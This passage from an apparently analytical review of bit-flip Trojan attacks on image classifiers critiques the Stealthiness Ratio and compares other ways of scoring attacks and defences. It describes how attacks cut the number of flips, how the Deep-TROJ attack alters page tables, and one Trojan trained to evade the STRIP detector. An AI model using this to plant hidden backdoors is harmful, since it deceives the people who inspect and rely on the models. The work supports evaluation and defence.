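Attackers can also flip fewer bits by using a more conspicuous trigger. Chen and colleagues varied the size of ProFlip's square patch on CIFAR-10. When the patch covered 6.25% of the image, 42 flips achieved a 91.1% success rate, short of the 94% target. When it covered 11.82%, three flips achieved 96.6%. HPT adds faint noise to the whole image and shifts its pixels slightly. Raising the maximum noise from 0.04 to 0.05, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced the number of flips from 12 to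 six and raised the success rate from 94.1% to 97.9%. The larger patch and the stronger noise both reduce the number of changes in memory, but they alter the image more, which might help a person or an input filter detect the trigger.

A count of flipped bits does not measure how easily a person or a classifier can detect the altered images. Bai and colleagues designed HPT with human viewers in mind. They showed 15 participants altered images from five attacks and asked for scores from 1 to 5, with higher scores for changes that were harder to see. HPT averaged 4.0, and the square patch of Rakin and colleagues averaged 1.0. On ImageNet, a simple classifier also separated the patched images from clean ones 98.0% of the time, using heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the network's output.

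OneFlip makes only a moderate change to one weight, so the trigger must push an unusually large signal through it. In a worked example, Li and colleagues have the trigger raise a neuron's output from 0.1 to 10. Making the trigger nearly invisible sharply reduced that output, so they settled on a compromise. Someone inspecting activations might notice the unusually large output even though only one bit in the stored network has changed.

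*Highly Evasive Targeted Bit-Trojan on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) makes a related criticism, that earlier work concentrated on whether bit-flip attacks could be carried out and seriously neglected evasiveness. The attack it presents, ETBT, is designed to reduce the number of flips, keep the Trojaned network's activations close to those of a clean one, and limit changes in accuracy. An observer could measure changes in activations and accuracy. How the number of flips relates to evasiveness is less clear, because the paper lists fewer flips as an improvement in evasiveness but explains in the same sentence that they make the attack easier to execute.

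### One address, 128 weights

In the attacks covered so far, n_b and w_b differ by at most a factor of eight. The difference can be larger in Deep-TROJ, an attack by Ahmed and colleagues, because it flips bits in the computer's page table instead of in the weights. The page table records where in physical memory each block of data is stored, so changing it can make the program read the wrong block of weights. In their model, a block holds 128 weights, and a single flipped bit in an address can replace all of them.

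The attack works well even though the attacker can only use blocks that already exist and cannot choose new values. Ahmed and colleagues allowed five address changes. In ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.41% to 92.27%, while the success rate rose from 8.98% to 99.07%. On ImageNet, the success rate was above 99.5% for all nine networks they attacked, and accuracy fell by at most 0.63 points. The success rate on CIFAR-10 was lower for MobileNetV2, at 92.2%.

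How big is this attack? Ahmed and colleagues set their five address changes beside 413 flips for the method of Rakin and colleagues and 12 for ProFlip, under the heading "iterations". But an address in their model has 16 bits, so changing one takes between one and 16 flips, and changing five takes between five and 80. Li and colleagues put Deep-TROJ in the region of 100 flips in their own comparison of earlier attacks. By our arithmetic, the possible counts are:

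| What one counts | Deep-TROJ with five address changes |
|---|---|
| Addresses changed | 5 |
| Bits flipped in the page table | 5 to 80 |
| Weights that differ when the network runs | up to 640 |
| Weight bits that differ when the network runs | up to 5,120 |
| Bits flipped where the weights are stored | 0 |

Deep-TROJ could need fewer bit flips than ProFlip, but when the network runs, it could make 320 times as many weights differ as ProFlip's two-weight Trojan in ResNet-18. Someone who inspected the original memory locations would find every weight intact, because the network is reading from the wrong place. To describe the network that produces the answers, w_b has to count the weights as the running program reads them, which makes it up to 640 here.

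## The Stealthiness Ratio and how it behaves

Rakin and colleagues call their attack TBT, short for Targeted Bit Trojan. Their Stealthiness Ratio merges its clean accuracy, attack success rate and changed-weight count into one number:

SR = (TA − (100 − ASR)) / w_b = (TA + ASR − 100) / w_b

100 − ASR is the attack's failure rate, so the numerator is clean accuracy minus failure rate. Rakin and colleagues write that a higher ratio means the attack leaves the model's normal operation unchanged and is "less likely to be detected", while a lower one means the attacker could not conceal it. They did not test this by running a detector on high- and low-scoring attacks. The paper dates from 2019, and they published it in 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

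### What the formula computes

If the tester measures TA and ASR on the same images, the numerator, TA + ASR − 100, is the smallest possible percentage of images on which the Trojan works fully, meaning that the network gives the correct label without the trigger and the attacker's label with it. For example, if the attacked network labels 86 of 100 images correctly without the trigger and assigns 93 to the target class with it, then 14 images fail the first test and 7 fail the second, so at least 79 pass both. Dividing by w_b gives this minimum per changed weight.

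The ratio can't exceed 100/w_b, because neither percentage can exceed 100. An attack that changes ten weights can score at most 10, one that changes 150 at most 0.67, and one that retrains all of a network's 11 million weights at most 0.000009, however little it affects the network's behaviour on ordinary images.

The score is also an exchange rate between weights and percentage points. If an attack with a score of s manages with one weight fewer, it can lose s points of clean accuracy and keep the same score:

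(s × w_b − s) / (w_b − 1) = s

For an attack with a score of 5.9, changing one fewer weight offsets a 5.9-point loss of accuracy, which a tester with 500 images would probably detect. At a score of 0.000009, it offsets a loss of only nine millionths of a point. An inspector's chance of finding a Trojan is unlikely to depend on weights and accuracy in this way.

### Recomputing the published scores

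Rakin and colleagues compared TBT with Trojan NN and BadNets on the VGG-16 network. We calculated the last column of the table ourselves, using clean accuracy after the attack.

| Images | Attack | Accuracy before (%) | TA (%) | ASR (%) | w_b | SR, published | SR, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TBT | 91.42 | 86.34 | 93.15 | 150 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan NN | 91.42 | 88.16 | 93.71 | 5,120 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
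| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 91.42 | 87.91 | 99.80 | 11 million | 0 | 0.0000080 |
| SVHN | TBT | 99.56 | 73.87 | 73.81 | 150 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| SVHN | Trojan NN | 99.56 | 75.32 | 75.50 | 5,120 | 0.009 | 0.0099 |
| SVHN | BadNets | 99.56 | 98.95 | 99.98 | 11 million | 0 | 0.0000090 |

The published TBT score on CIFAR-10 does not match the one calculated from the numbers beside it. The researchers may have used the accuracy before the attack, 91.42%, which gives 0.56. Or they may have divided by the number of weights that actually changed, which could be slightly lower than the 150 they allowed. They list 142 changed weights in a similar experiment on ResNet-18 with the same trigger size, and dividing by 142 also gives 0.56. Neither explanation works for SVHN, where the published score is 0.32 but the first would give 0.49 and the second 0.34. The two Trojan NN scores match the formula if the results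 are truncated instead of rounded.

These discrepancies do not change the order of the three attacks, but they show how sensitive the score is to a small difference in counting. For one ResNet-18 result, with 89.38% clean accuracy and a 93.41% success rate, the paper reports 150 changed weights in one place and 145 in two others. The score is 0.55 with 150 changed weights and 0.57 with 145.

The count for BadNets is also rough. Eleven million is about the number of weights in ResNet-18, but this comparison used VGG-16, which is usually larger. According to the text, TBT changes about 6 million times fewer parameters than BadNets, but 11 million divided by 150 is only about 73,000. The factor of about 3,000 given for ImageNet also seems wrong, because TBT again changed 150 weights and the network was ResNet-18. Correcting these figures would not improve BadNets' score much, because any attack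 that retrains a whole network of this size will have a score that rounds to zero.

### The SVHN result

On SVHN, TBT's Stealthiness Ratio is about 35,000 times higher than that of BadNets, although TBT did worse on both clean accuracy and attack success. TBT lowered clean accuracy by 25.7 percentage points and its attack succeeded 73.81% of the time, while BadNets lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points and succeeded 99.98% of the time.

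Someone who knew that the original network was 99.56% accurate could notice the TBT version with only a few test images. On 20 photographs of house numbers, the original would make 0.09 errors on average, and the TBT version about five. Chen and colleagues remark that an accuracy drop of this size "may reveal the Trojan attack". Detecting the 0.6-point drop from BadNets would take hundreds of images or more.

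TBT would have kept its rank even if its clean accuracy had fallen to 26.2%, with the same attack success rate and the same 150 changed weights. Its score would still have been about seven times that of BadNets, although a model that misreads about three in four street-number digits is close to useless.

Elsewhere in their paper, Rakin and colleagues use "stealthiness" in the ordinary sense. They criticize attacks that poison training data for "poor stealthiness", by which they mean poor accuracy on clean data. By that standard, BadNets is much stealthier than TBT on SVHN. The researchers acknowledge that BadNets had higher accuracy and a higher success rate, but attribute this to the attacker's ability to poison the training data, which they consider a much stronger requirement. That is a good reason to regard TBT as more practical in some settings, but it doesn't affect which network looks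 more normal to someone who tests it.

### Fewer weights, higher score

The comparison with BadNets might be an unfair test of the ratio because the two kinds of attack are very different. Rakin and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they attacked the same network, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same trigger size and varied only how many weights TBT could change. The network's accuracy before the attack was 91.9%. They did not publish the ratio for these attacks, so we calculated the last two columns ourselves.

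| w_b | Bit flips | TA (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR (%) | TA + ASR − 100 | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.54 | 12.4 | 79.70 | 59.2 | 5.92 |
| 24 | 84 | 82.28 | 9.6 | 91.93 | 74.2 | 3.09 |
| 48 | 173 | 81.80 | 10.1 | 89.45 | 71.3 | 1.48 |
| 97 | 413 | 89.09 | 2.8 | 93.23 | 82.3 | 0.85 |
| 145 | 623 | 89.38 | 2.5 | 93.41 | 82.8 | 0.57 |
| 188 | 803 | 89.23 | 2.7 | 95.62 | 84.9 | 0.45 |

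The score falls at every step, and the version with by far the best score has the largest loss of accuracy and the lowest success rate. This happens because, from the top row to the bottom one, the numerator grows by a factor of 1.4 and the denominator by a factor of 19.

Changing more weights raises the score only if the numerator grows by a larger factor than the number of weights. The numerator was 59.2 at ten weights and cannot exceed 100, so it could grow at most 1.7-fold. A Trojan that changed 17 weights would score less than the 5.92 reached at ten, even with perfect clean accuracy and a perfect success rate.

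Rakin and colleagues call about 97 weights the optimum, although another version has a higher score. They reason that changing more weights barely improves clean accuracy and takes far too many bit flips. The table supports this. Going from 48 weights to 97 adds 11.1 points to the numerator, while going from 97 to 145 adds half a point and requires another 210 flips. An attacker deciding when to stop needs to know what the next few weights would add, but the ratio can't show where the gains level off because it divides the total effect by the total count.

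The paper's abstract features the 24-weight version, which has 84 flips. In their discussion, the researchers call it an "aggressive" attack, suited to someone who isn't worried about losing accuracy or stealthiness. Its ratio is 3.6 times that of the version they recommend. They also attacked a different type of network, Network in Network, with a 99% success rate but only 77% clean accuracy. They say such poor accuracy may give defences more chance to detect the attack. The ten-weight version, which had the best ratio of all, had an accuracy of 79.5%.

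ProFlip changes so few parameters that the number changed can completely determine how its attacks rank. Chen and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 once for each of the ten target classes. By our arithmetic, the five attacks that changed three parameters score between 27 and 29, the four that changed two score between 42 and 44, and the one that changed a single parameter scores 89. Clean accuracy makes almost no difference to the score. The attack targeting class 1 changed three parameters and scores 28.6, with accuracy at 91.1%. The attack targeting class 7 changed two and scores 41.9, even though accuracy fell to 89.0%.

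Counting bits instead of parameters would change the order of these results, because the attack on class 1 changed more parameters than the attack on class 2 but flipped fewer bits. The class 1 attack scores higher per flipped bit (12.3 to 7.1) but lower per changed parameter (28.6 to 42.5). If the ratio measured how hard a Trojan is to detect, the ranking should not depend on which of these two reasonable units is used.

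### Larger triggers, higher score

The formula has no term for the trigger, although the trigger is the part of the attack a person looking at the image is most likely to see. Rakin and colleagues varied the size of TBT's square patch while keeping the number of changed weights between 142 and 149. The score rises with each increase in patch size, from 0.45 at 8 by 8 pixels (6.25% of the image) to 0.61 at 11 by 11 pixels (11.82%). The researchers warn that a larger trigger may expose the attacker to defences that look for Trojans.

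Part of this increase is reasonable. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 90.6% as the patch grew, so the version with the largest trigger would be the hardest to catch by testing on ordinary images. That version would also be the easiest to catch by looking at triggered images, but a single score can't show both effects.

The effect is much stronger with ProFlip, because a larger trigger also reduces the number of changed parameters. Over the same range of patch sizes, that number fell from nine to one, and clean accuracy changed by less than a point between the smallest and largest patches. The score rose from 9.2 to 88.9.

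Making the trigger harder to see lowers the Stealthiness Ratio. When Bai and colleagues tried TBT with a transparent patch on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, its attack success rate fell from 90.2% to 56.6%, and its clean accuracy fell too. The ratio's numerator therefore dropped by at least 33.6 points, which makes the ratio much lower for the same number of changed weights. Yet their human viewers rated the transparent patch 2.8 out of 5 for being hard to notice, against 1.0 for the ordinary one. Rakin and colleagues saw the same conflict when they limited how strongly the trigger could alter each pixel, and concluded that an attacker who wants a less detectable trigger has to give up some attack strength.

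### One point of accuracy for one point of success

The ratio adds clean accuracy and attack success, so a point of one can replace a point of the other, even if this makes the attack easier to detect. For the same w_b, an attack with 73% clean accuracy and a 100% success rate scores the same as one with 100% clean accuracy and a 73% success rate. If the original network had 100% clean accuracy, a tester with ordinary images would be suspicious of the first network but would find nothing wrong with the second.

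The published results contain milder cases in which the network with lower clean accuracy gets the higher score. Rakin and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 with each CIFAR-10 class as the target, allowing 150 changed weights each time. Targeting class 4 left the network with 84.4% clean accuracy, against 86.7% for class 7, but class 4 scores slightly higher (0.49 against 0.48) because its trigger worked more often. Scores for the ten classes range from 0.41 to 0.60. Class 1 has the highest, with a loss of only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and a trigger that worked 99.0% of the time. The ten-weight attack lost 12.4 points but scores nearly ten times as high as class 1.

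ProFlip's search has a setting that weights clean accuracy against attack success. Chen and colleagues, who describe this as a trade-off between stealthiness and effectiveness, tried four values, and each resulting attack changed two parameters. The value that favoured accuracy most produced the highest clean accuracy, 90.38%, and the lowest ratio, 43.3. The two values that favoured it least produced a clean accuracy of 89.44% and a ratio of 43.6. These differences are small, but a measure of stealth should rise with clean accuracy, and here the ratio fell.

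The ratio also uses the level of clean accuracy, although a tester would care about how far it dropped. On ImageNet, TBT changed 150 weights of a ResNet-18, which kept 69.14% clean accuracy, and the attack had a 99.98% success rate, for a score of 0.46. Chen and colleagues put the accuracy of an unattacked ResNet-18 on ImageNet at 69%, so the attack seems to have barely reduced accuracy. TBT's attack on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 lost 5.1 points of accuracy and had a lower success rate, but it scores higher, at 0.53. CIFAR-10 is an easier task, so its networks start with higher accuracy.

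Deep-TROJ, the attack on memory addresses, gives an even closer comparison on ImageNet. It lowered the accuracy of VGG-11 by 0.01 points and that of ResNet-152 by 0.06, with success rates of 99.98% and 99.89%. From Ahmed and colleagues' results, we calculate numerators of 69.0 and 78.1. VGG-11's is lower because the network was less accurate before the attack.

### Cases in which nothing works

A measure of an attack should give a poor result when the attack fails. The following examples use a ten-class network with equal-sized classes and an original accuracy of 91.9%.

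| Case | TA (%) | ASR (%) | w_b | SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One changed weight with no effect, target-class images counted | 91.9 | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| One changed weight with no effect, target-class images excluded | 91.9 | 0.9 | 1 | −7.2 |
| 100 changed weights with no effect, target-class images excluded | 91.9 | 0.9 | 100 | −0.07 |
| One change that makes the network label everything as the target class | 10 | 100 | 1 | 10 |
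| No changed weights | 91.9 | 10 | 0 | undefined |

In the first row, someone has changed one weight that has no effect on the network. There is no Trojan, but the score is more than twice that of the TBT version with 97 changed weights. The same problem arises with the accuracy and attack success that Ahmed and colleagues measured on six CIFAR-10 networks before attacking them. Changing one weight with no effect would give those networks scores from 1.2 to 4.1. Only the ten-weight version of TBT scores above 4.1.

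The second row describes the same network, tested without images that already belong to the target class. This change alone turns the score from positive to negative. Papers differ on whether to exclude these images.

When the numerator is negative, changing more weights raises the score, because dividing a negative number by a larger count brings it closer to zero. Changing 100 weights to no effect therefore scores higher than changing one. The numerator is negative whenever clean accuracy is lower than the attack's failure rate. On CIFAR-10 this happens only with very weak attacks, but it happens more easily on harder tasks. For example, if an ImageNet network has 69% accuracy and a Trojan doesn't reduce that accuracy but works on only a quarter of triggered images, the numerator is −6, and achieving the same result with fewer weights would lower the score. For the unattacked networks that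 Ahmed and colleagues tested, the numerators range from −20 to −31 on ImageNet and from −31 to −39 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

The fourth row is the case where changing a single parameter makes the network give every image the target label. The attack counts as successful every time, and clean accuracy is 10%, the share of images that really belong to that class. Anyone using the network would quickly notice the failure, yet it scores 10, higher than any TBT result. On a balanced task with two classes, the same failure would score 50.

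The last row matters because some working Trojans leave every stored weight unchanged, though attacks in the usual sense change at least one. Clements and Lao alter the chip, and Deep-TROJ alters the page table. By our arithmetic, the ratio for Deep-TROJ on ResNet-18 (92.49% clean accuracy, 99.63% success rate) is undefined if one counts stored weights, 18.4 if one counts the five changed addresses, and as low as 0.14 if one counts every weight that could differ when the network runs.

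At the other extreme, when an attack changes only one weight, the division has no effect and the ratio is TA + ASR − 100. Attackers can now plant a Trojan with a single flip, and the ratio can distinguish between these attacks only by the sum of their TA and ASR.

The ratio is hardest to defend when a trigger works without a Trojan. The HPT trigger that Bai and colleagues optimised for the unaltered CIFAR-10 network succeeded 90.9% of the time, and that network's accuracy was about 94.8%. Flipping one bit that has no effect would give a ratio of about 86. The real attack flipped 12 bits, which must have altered at least two weights, so its ratio can't be higher than about 44. The useless flip would therefore score roughly twice as high as the real attack, even though the trigger would be exploiting a weakness the network already had.

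### What the ratio does measure

The ratio makes more sense as a measure of how much an attack achieves per changed weight. On SVHN, for example, TBT and Trojan NN had nearly the same clean accuracy (73.9% and 75.3%) and success rate (73.8% and 75.5%), but TBT changed 150 weights and Trojan NN changed 5,120. TBT's ratio is 32 times higher, close to the 34-fold difference in the number of changed weights. A reader who saw only accuracy and success rate would think Trojan NN slightly better and miss what was new about TBT, namely that it changed far fewer weights.

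This difference matters to an attacker who has to make each change through a memory fault. Rakin and colleagues describe the low w_b as their major contribution because it makes the attack possible on a network already in use. Few of the results above would be surprising if the ratio were called "effect per changed weight". It is normal for an efficiency score to be highest for a small, crude attack, even if that attack is too weak to be useful.

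The ratio is still a flawed measure of efficiency because its numerator includes the accuracy the network had before the attack, so a change with no effect can have a positive score. It also counts changed weights rather than the bits the attacker has to flip. It works best for comparing attacks on the same network with similar triggers, accuracy and success rates, but in those cases it adds little to the changed-weight counts.

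### What later papers used instead

Before TBT, Clements and Lao had already reported effectiveness, prediction agreement and the share of neurons they had to modify as separate measures. The third indicates how much hardware the attacker must change. On CIFAR-10, all ten versions of their attack had perfect scores on the first two measures, but the share of modified neurons ranged from 0.06% to 4.57%. Dividing by that share would have made their scores differ by up to 76-fold, even though a tester comparing labels could not tell the attacks apart.

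Few researchers who used TBT as a baseline seem to have adopted its ratio. Chen and colleagues used TBT's measure of trigger size but not the ratio, and Bai and colleagues compared HPT with TBT in separate columns for accuracy, attack success and bit flips. *Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (2022) treats effectiveness and stealthiness as two goals to balance and sets a separate limit on the number of flips. On CIFAR-10, the search starts with a limit of five flips and doubles it if the success rate on a sample of images is below 98%.

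Ahmed and colleagues, including Rakin, report Deep-TROJ's accuracy, success rate and number of address changes, but not the ratio. Their comparison with TBT contains a mistake even though it lists the measures in separate columns. It gives TBT 89.38% accuracy, a 93.41% success rate and 413 steps, but in the TBT paper that accuracy and success rate belong to the version with 623 flips. The 413-flip version had 89.09% accuracy and a 93.23% success rate.

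Other work has also judged these attacks without combining the numbers. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets separate thresholds for the drop in clean accuracy and the success rate. *Aegis* (2023) presents a defence that adds internal classifiers so that many inputs can leave the network early, and it compares defences against TBT by how far they reduce the success rate. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, considers a Trojan stealthy if the attacked model performs about as well as the original on clean inputs. It measures the trigger's visibility separately, using pixel differences.

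## Combining the three numbers without dividing

Rakin and colleagues tried six versions of TBT on ResNet-18, and the one with the highest Stealthiness Ratio has the lowest clean accuracy and attack success rate. Researchers have also combined measurements like these without dividing, and each method can be tested on the same six versions.

### Thresholds

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that overwrites some of a network's weights in memory while the system is running. The paper calls an attack "effective" if clean accuracy drops by at most five points and the trigger works more than 90% of the time, and "highly effective" if accuracy drops by less than one point and the trigger works more than 95% of the time. The researchers set no threshold for the number of changed weights, but look for the smallest change that meets either definition.

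The table applies these grades to TBT, using the 91.9% accuracy that the network had before the attack.

| w_b | Accuracy lost (points) | ASR (%) | Grade | Beaten on all three numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4 | 79.70 | None | No |
| 24 | 9.6 | 91.93 | None | No |
| 48 | 10.1 | 89.45 | None | Yes, by 24 weights |
| 97 | 2.8 | 93.23 | Effective | No |
| 145 | 2.5 | 93.41 | Effective | No |
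| 188 | 2.7 | 95.62 | Effective | No |

The smallest version that passes changes 97 weights, and Rakin and colleagues also considered it the best. No version is highly effective. The one that changes 188 weights has a high enough success rate but loses too much accuracy.

Applying thresholds therefore gives the same result as the researchers' judgment here, which the ratio did not. But the result depends on where the thresholds are set. If the attacker could accept a ten-point loss of accuracy, the smallest version to pass would be the one with 24 weights. If the attacker insisted on 95% success and a loss of at most five points, only the version with 188 weights would pass. The live-attack paper says that attackers will define their own criteria and that its thresholds are for clarity.

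A threshold can also turn a tiny difference into a different grade. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the trigger worked 98.4% of the time and accuracy fell by 1.07 points, from 95.01% to 93.94%. The attack would have earned the higher grade if the model had classified eight more of the 10,000 test images correctly. Two other CIFAR-10 results, apparently from the same settings, differ by 0.33 points of accuracy, so random variation between training runs can be larger than the margin that decides the grade.

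The success threshold also doesn't account for how often the trigger works without a Trojan. In the same paper, the unmodified classifier of malicious PDF files already gave the attacker's desired answer on 54% of triggered files, and the unmodified CIFAR-10 network did so on 10% of triggered images. To reach 90%, the attack had to add about 36 percentage points for the PDF classifier and 80 for the CIFAR-10 network.

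### Versions that no other version beats

We can rule out some attacks without choosing any thresholds. One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on all three numbers and better on at least one. Among the six versions of TBT, only the one that changes 48 weights is dominated. The version that changes 24 weights dominates it, with higher clean accuracy (82.28% against 81.80%), a higher success rate and half as many changed weights. Counting flipped bits instead of weights gives the same result, because both counts put the six versions in the same order.

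That leaves five versions, and the choice among them depends on what the attacker values. The version that changes ten weights changes the fewest, the one that changes 145 has the highest clean accuracy, and the one that changes 188 has the highest attack success rate. The other two are compromises among these three goals.

Suppose an attacker sets thresholds for accuracy and success rate, then picks the version with the fewest changed weights that meets both. The attacker will never pick the 48-weight version, because the 24-weight version meets any thresholds that the 48-weight version meets. The other five versions are undominated, and the attacker would pick any one of them if the thresholds were just below its own accuracy and success rate. The choice among those five therefore depends on the attacker's preferences.

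A version can stay in the non-dominated set because of small differences that could be due to chance. For example, changing 145 weights instead of 97 raises clean accuracy by 0.29 points and the success rate by 0.18. If these gains are due to chance, the 97-weight version does just as well with a third fewer changes, so it dominates the 145-weight version.

*LADDER* (2024) uses this idea to design triggers. It treats effectiveness, stealthiness and robustness as separate goals, and reports that they conflict and that good coefficients for balancing them in a single formula are hard to find. It searches without coefficients but still adds a preference-based selection step to remove impractical triggers.

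### Trade-off curves

A single pair of accuracy and success figures shows one combination an attack achieved, but not the others the attacker could have reached. In the TrojanZoo paper, Pang and colleagues write that most studies report the attack success rate and the drop in clean accuracy, and that these two numbers are "insufficient to describe the attack's ability of trading between" them.

Their alternative is to run each attack many times while varying the share of training images that carry the trigger. A larger share tends to make the trigger more reliable but reduce ordinary accuracy somewhat. They keep the accuracy drop within 3%, rescale the drop and the success rate to run from 0 to 1, and plot one against the other. The area under the curve summarises the trade-off, and a smaller area means that the attack achieves more success for a given drop in accuracy.

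All the plotted attacks had strongly curved lines, so an attacker could greatly increase attack success for a disproportionately small loss of accuracy. IMC, which optimises the trigger and the network together, had the smallest area.

However, the rescaling removes the actual levels. If one attack's success rate rises from 40% to 60% and another's rises from 90% to 100%, their rescaled curves can be identical. The area describes how an attack trades accuracy for success, but readers still need the original figures to know whether the attack works. The area also leaves out the number of changed weights.

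For TBT, the more useful curves plot clean accuracy and attack success against the number of changes, which Rakin and colleagues measured in flipped bits. Leaving out the dominated version, we calculated the steps between the others as follows.

| Step | Extra weights | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Change in ASR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 24 weights | 14 | +2.7 | +12.2 |
| 24 to 97 weights | 73 | +6.8 | +1.3 |
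| 97 to 145 weights | 48 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| 145 to 188 weights | 43 | −0.2 | +2.2 |

The first 14 extra weights mostly raise attack success, and the next 73 mostly restore accuracy. After that, the gains are small. Only the last step lowers accuracy to raise attack success. Drawing such curves requires several versions of an attack.

Pang and colleagues also plotted attack success against the transparency of the trigger, again with the accuracy drop kept within 3%. For most attacks, success fell sharply once transparency passed 0.6, on a scale where 1 would make the trigger invisible. IMC and one other attack were hardly affected. Because these curves include transparency, they give some indication of whether a person looking at the image would notice the trigger.

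### Sums and their exchange rates

Adding the three numbers requires a price for each. One simple score for an attack is

TA + ASR − c × w_b

where c is the number of percentage points that one changed weight costs. A point of clean accuracy counts the same as a point of attack success, as it does in the numerator of the Stealthiness Ratio. By our arithmetic, the best version of TBT depends on c:

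| Price of one changed weight, c (points) | Best version |
|---|---|
| Below 0.028 | 188 weights |
| 0.028 to 0.11 | 97 weights |
| 0.11 to 1.07 | 24 weights |
| Above 1.07 | 10 weights |

Anyone who uses this sum and agrees with Rakin and colleagues that the 97-weight version is best must value one percentage point at between 9 and 36 changed weights. When accuracy and success are counted equally, the 145-weight version never scores best, however many weights a point is worth, although no other version dominates it. It could score best only if a point of accuracy counted about five times as much as a point of success. An advantage of the sum over the ratio is that readers can see how much each number counts and disagree.

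Papers on defences use a published sum, the defence effectiveness rating (DER). *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) introduced it to judge methods that try to remove a Trojan from a network:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

ΔASR is the drop in attack success after the defence and ΔACC is the drop in clean accuracy, both as proportions. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 0% without reducing accuracy scores 1, and one that changes neither scores 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, fine-tuning a network with a BadNets Trojan reduced accuracy from 91.82% to 90.29% and attack success from 93.79% to 1.70%. The rating is therefore (0.9209 − 0.0153 + 1)/2, or 0.953, which matches the published figure.

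The rating gives one point of accuracy the same weight as one point of attack success. Suppose a defence made that BadNets network give every image the same wrong label, one that is not the attacker's target. Attack success would be 0% and accuracy about 10%. The network would be useless, but the defence would score 0.56, higher than doing nothing. In a less extreme case from the same paper, a defence called ABL scored 0.81 after removing one Trojan completely but reducing the network's accuracy from 84.5% to 48.1%.

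The two max terms cause another problem. The paper justifies them by saying that defences rarely increase accuracy or attack success. But in its main CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy rose in 24 of 90 cases, by our count, and the formula treats each gain as zero. For example, two defences started from the same Trojaned network with 84.55% accuracy. Neural Cleanse raised accuracy to 90.87% and cut attack success to 4.56%, for a rating of 0.977. ANP lowered accuracy to 82.55% and cut attack success to 0.18%, for a rating of 0.989. ANP has the better rating although its network is 8.3 points less accurate, and Neural Cleanse would be ahead without the max terms.

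*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) traced many such gains to undertrained networks. It examined *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that plots clean accuracy against attack success for many pairs of attacks and defences and also gives their DER. For three of the benchmark's attacks, training stopped before a planned cut in the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights, which left the networks undertrained. Defences that retrain the network made them more accurate, and the DER formula hid the gain in 13 of the 15 results checked for these attacks. It hid no gains in 25 results for attacks with properly trained networks.

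They then ran the same defences on matching networks with almost no poisoned data and no working Trojan. For one of the three attacks, three of these defences raised accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the original training schedule and lowered it by 0.78 points under a corrected one. Much of the change in accuracy therefore did not come from removing a Trojan. This does not usually change the ranking of defences against a single attack, because they all start from the same network, but it matters when comparing ratings across attacks or interpreting a change in accuracy on its own. For example, *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports that its defence raised average accuracy from 91.34% to 91.70%. Xu and colleagues found that leaving out two undertrained networks reverses this result.

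Clean accuracy can also rise after an attack. In the live-attack paper, the clean accuracy of a network that predicts steering angles rose from 98.05% to as much as 100% after the researchers inserted a Trojan. Retraining the network on clean data alone produced a similar rise.

The rating is still popular as a summary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses it to compare methods that flag suspicious inputs, and reports an average of 0.93 for its own method against 0.83 for the next best. Readers also need the separate figures, because a rating of 0.93 could mean that attack success fell by 86 points with no loss of accuracy, or that it fell by 96 points and accuracy fell by ten.

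They also need to check that papers calculate the rating the same way. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) prints the formula with the two drops swapped, which would give a perfect defence a rating of −1. This is probably a misprint, since the paper reports ratings as high as 98.06%. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found significant inconsistencies in their metrics and experiments.

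### Observers the numbers leave out

Thresholds, dominance, curves and sums all make better use of clean accuracy, attack success and the changed-weight count than the ratio does. But a rule that uses only these numbers can't distinguish two attacks that share all three, even if one trigger is a bright square and the other is invisible. None of the three measures whether a person looking at a triggered image, or a program monitoring inputs, would notice the trigger. A composite ranking of footprints could cover such observers, but only because it uses other measurements.

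An experiment in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* shows that this can reverse a ranking. The researchers made two Trojaned versions of a network that reads handwritten digits, each with up to 1,000 changed weights per layer. They tested both with STRIP, the TrojanZoo filter that blends each input with clean images. The ordinary version was unusually certain about blends that contained the trigger, so a simple cut-off could catch them. The researchers trained the other version with extra terms in the objective that made its uncertainty nearly identical on triggered and clean inputs, and concluded that STRIP would not detect it.

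| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Grade | Could STRIP separate triggered inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.12 | 99.97 | Highly effective | Yes |
| Trained to evade STRIP | 97.36 | 95.16 | Effective | No |

The version that evades STRIP has lower clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate than the ordinary version, with the same limit on changed weights. If both versions changed as many weights as the limit allows, the ordinary version dominates the other, and any sum or ratio that rewards accuracy and success ranks it higher, even though STRIP would catch it.

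## Whether few changed weights make a Trojan hard to detect

When several attacks have similar accuracy and success rates, the Stealthiness Ratio gives the highest score to the one that changes the fewest weights. Rakin and colleagues take this as a sign of stealth. They write that TBT modifies only a very small part of the network and is therefore "less susceptible to attack detection schemes". They ran no detector on TBT, so their claim rests on reasoning. It needs at least one of these assumptions to hold:

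- Fewer changes leave less for an inspector to find.
- A change to a few weights is inconspicuous inside the network.
- A Trojan inserted after the inspections are over does not have to pass them.

### Comparing weights with a trusted record

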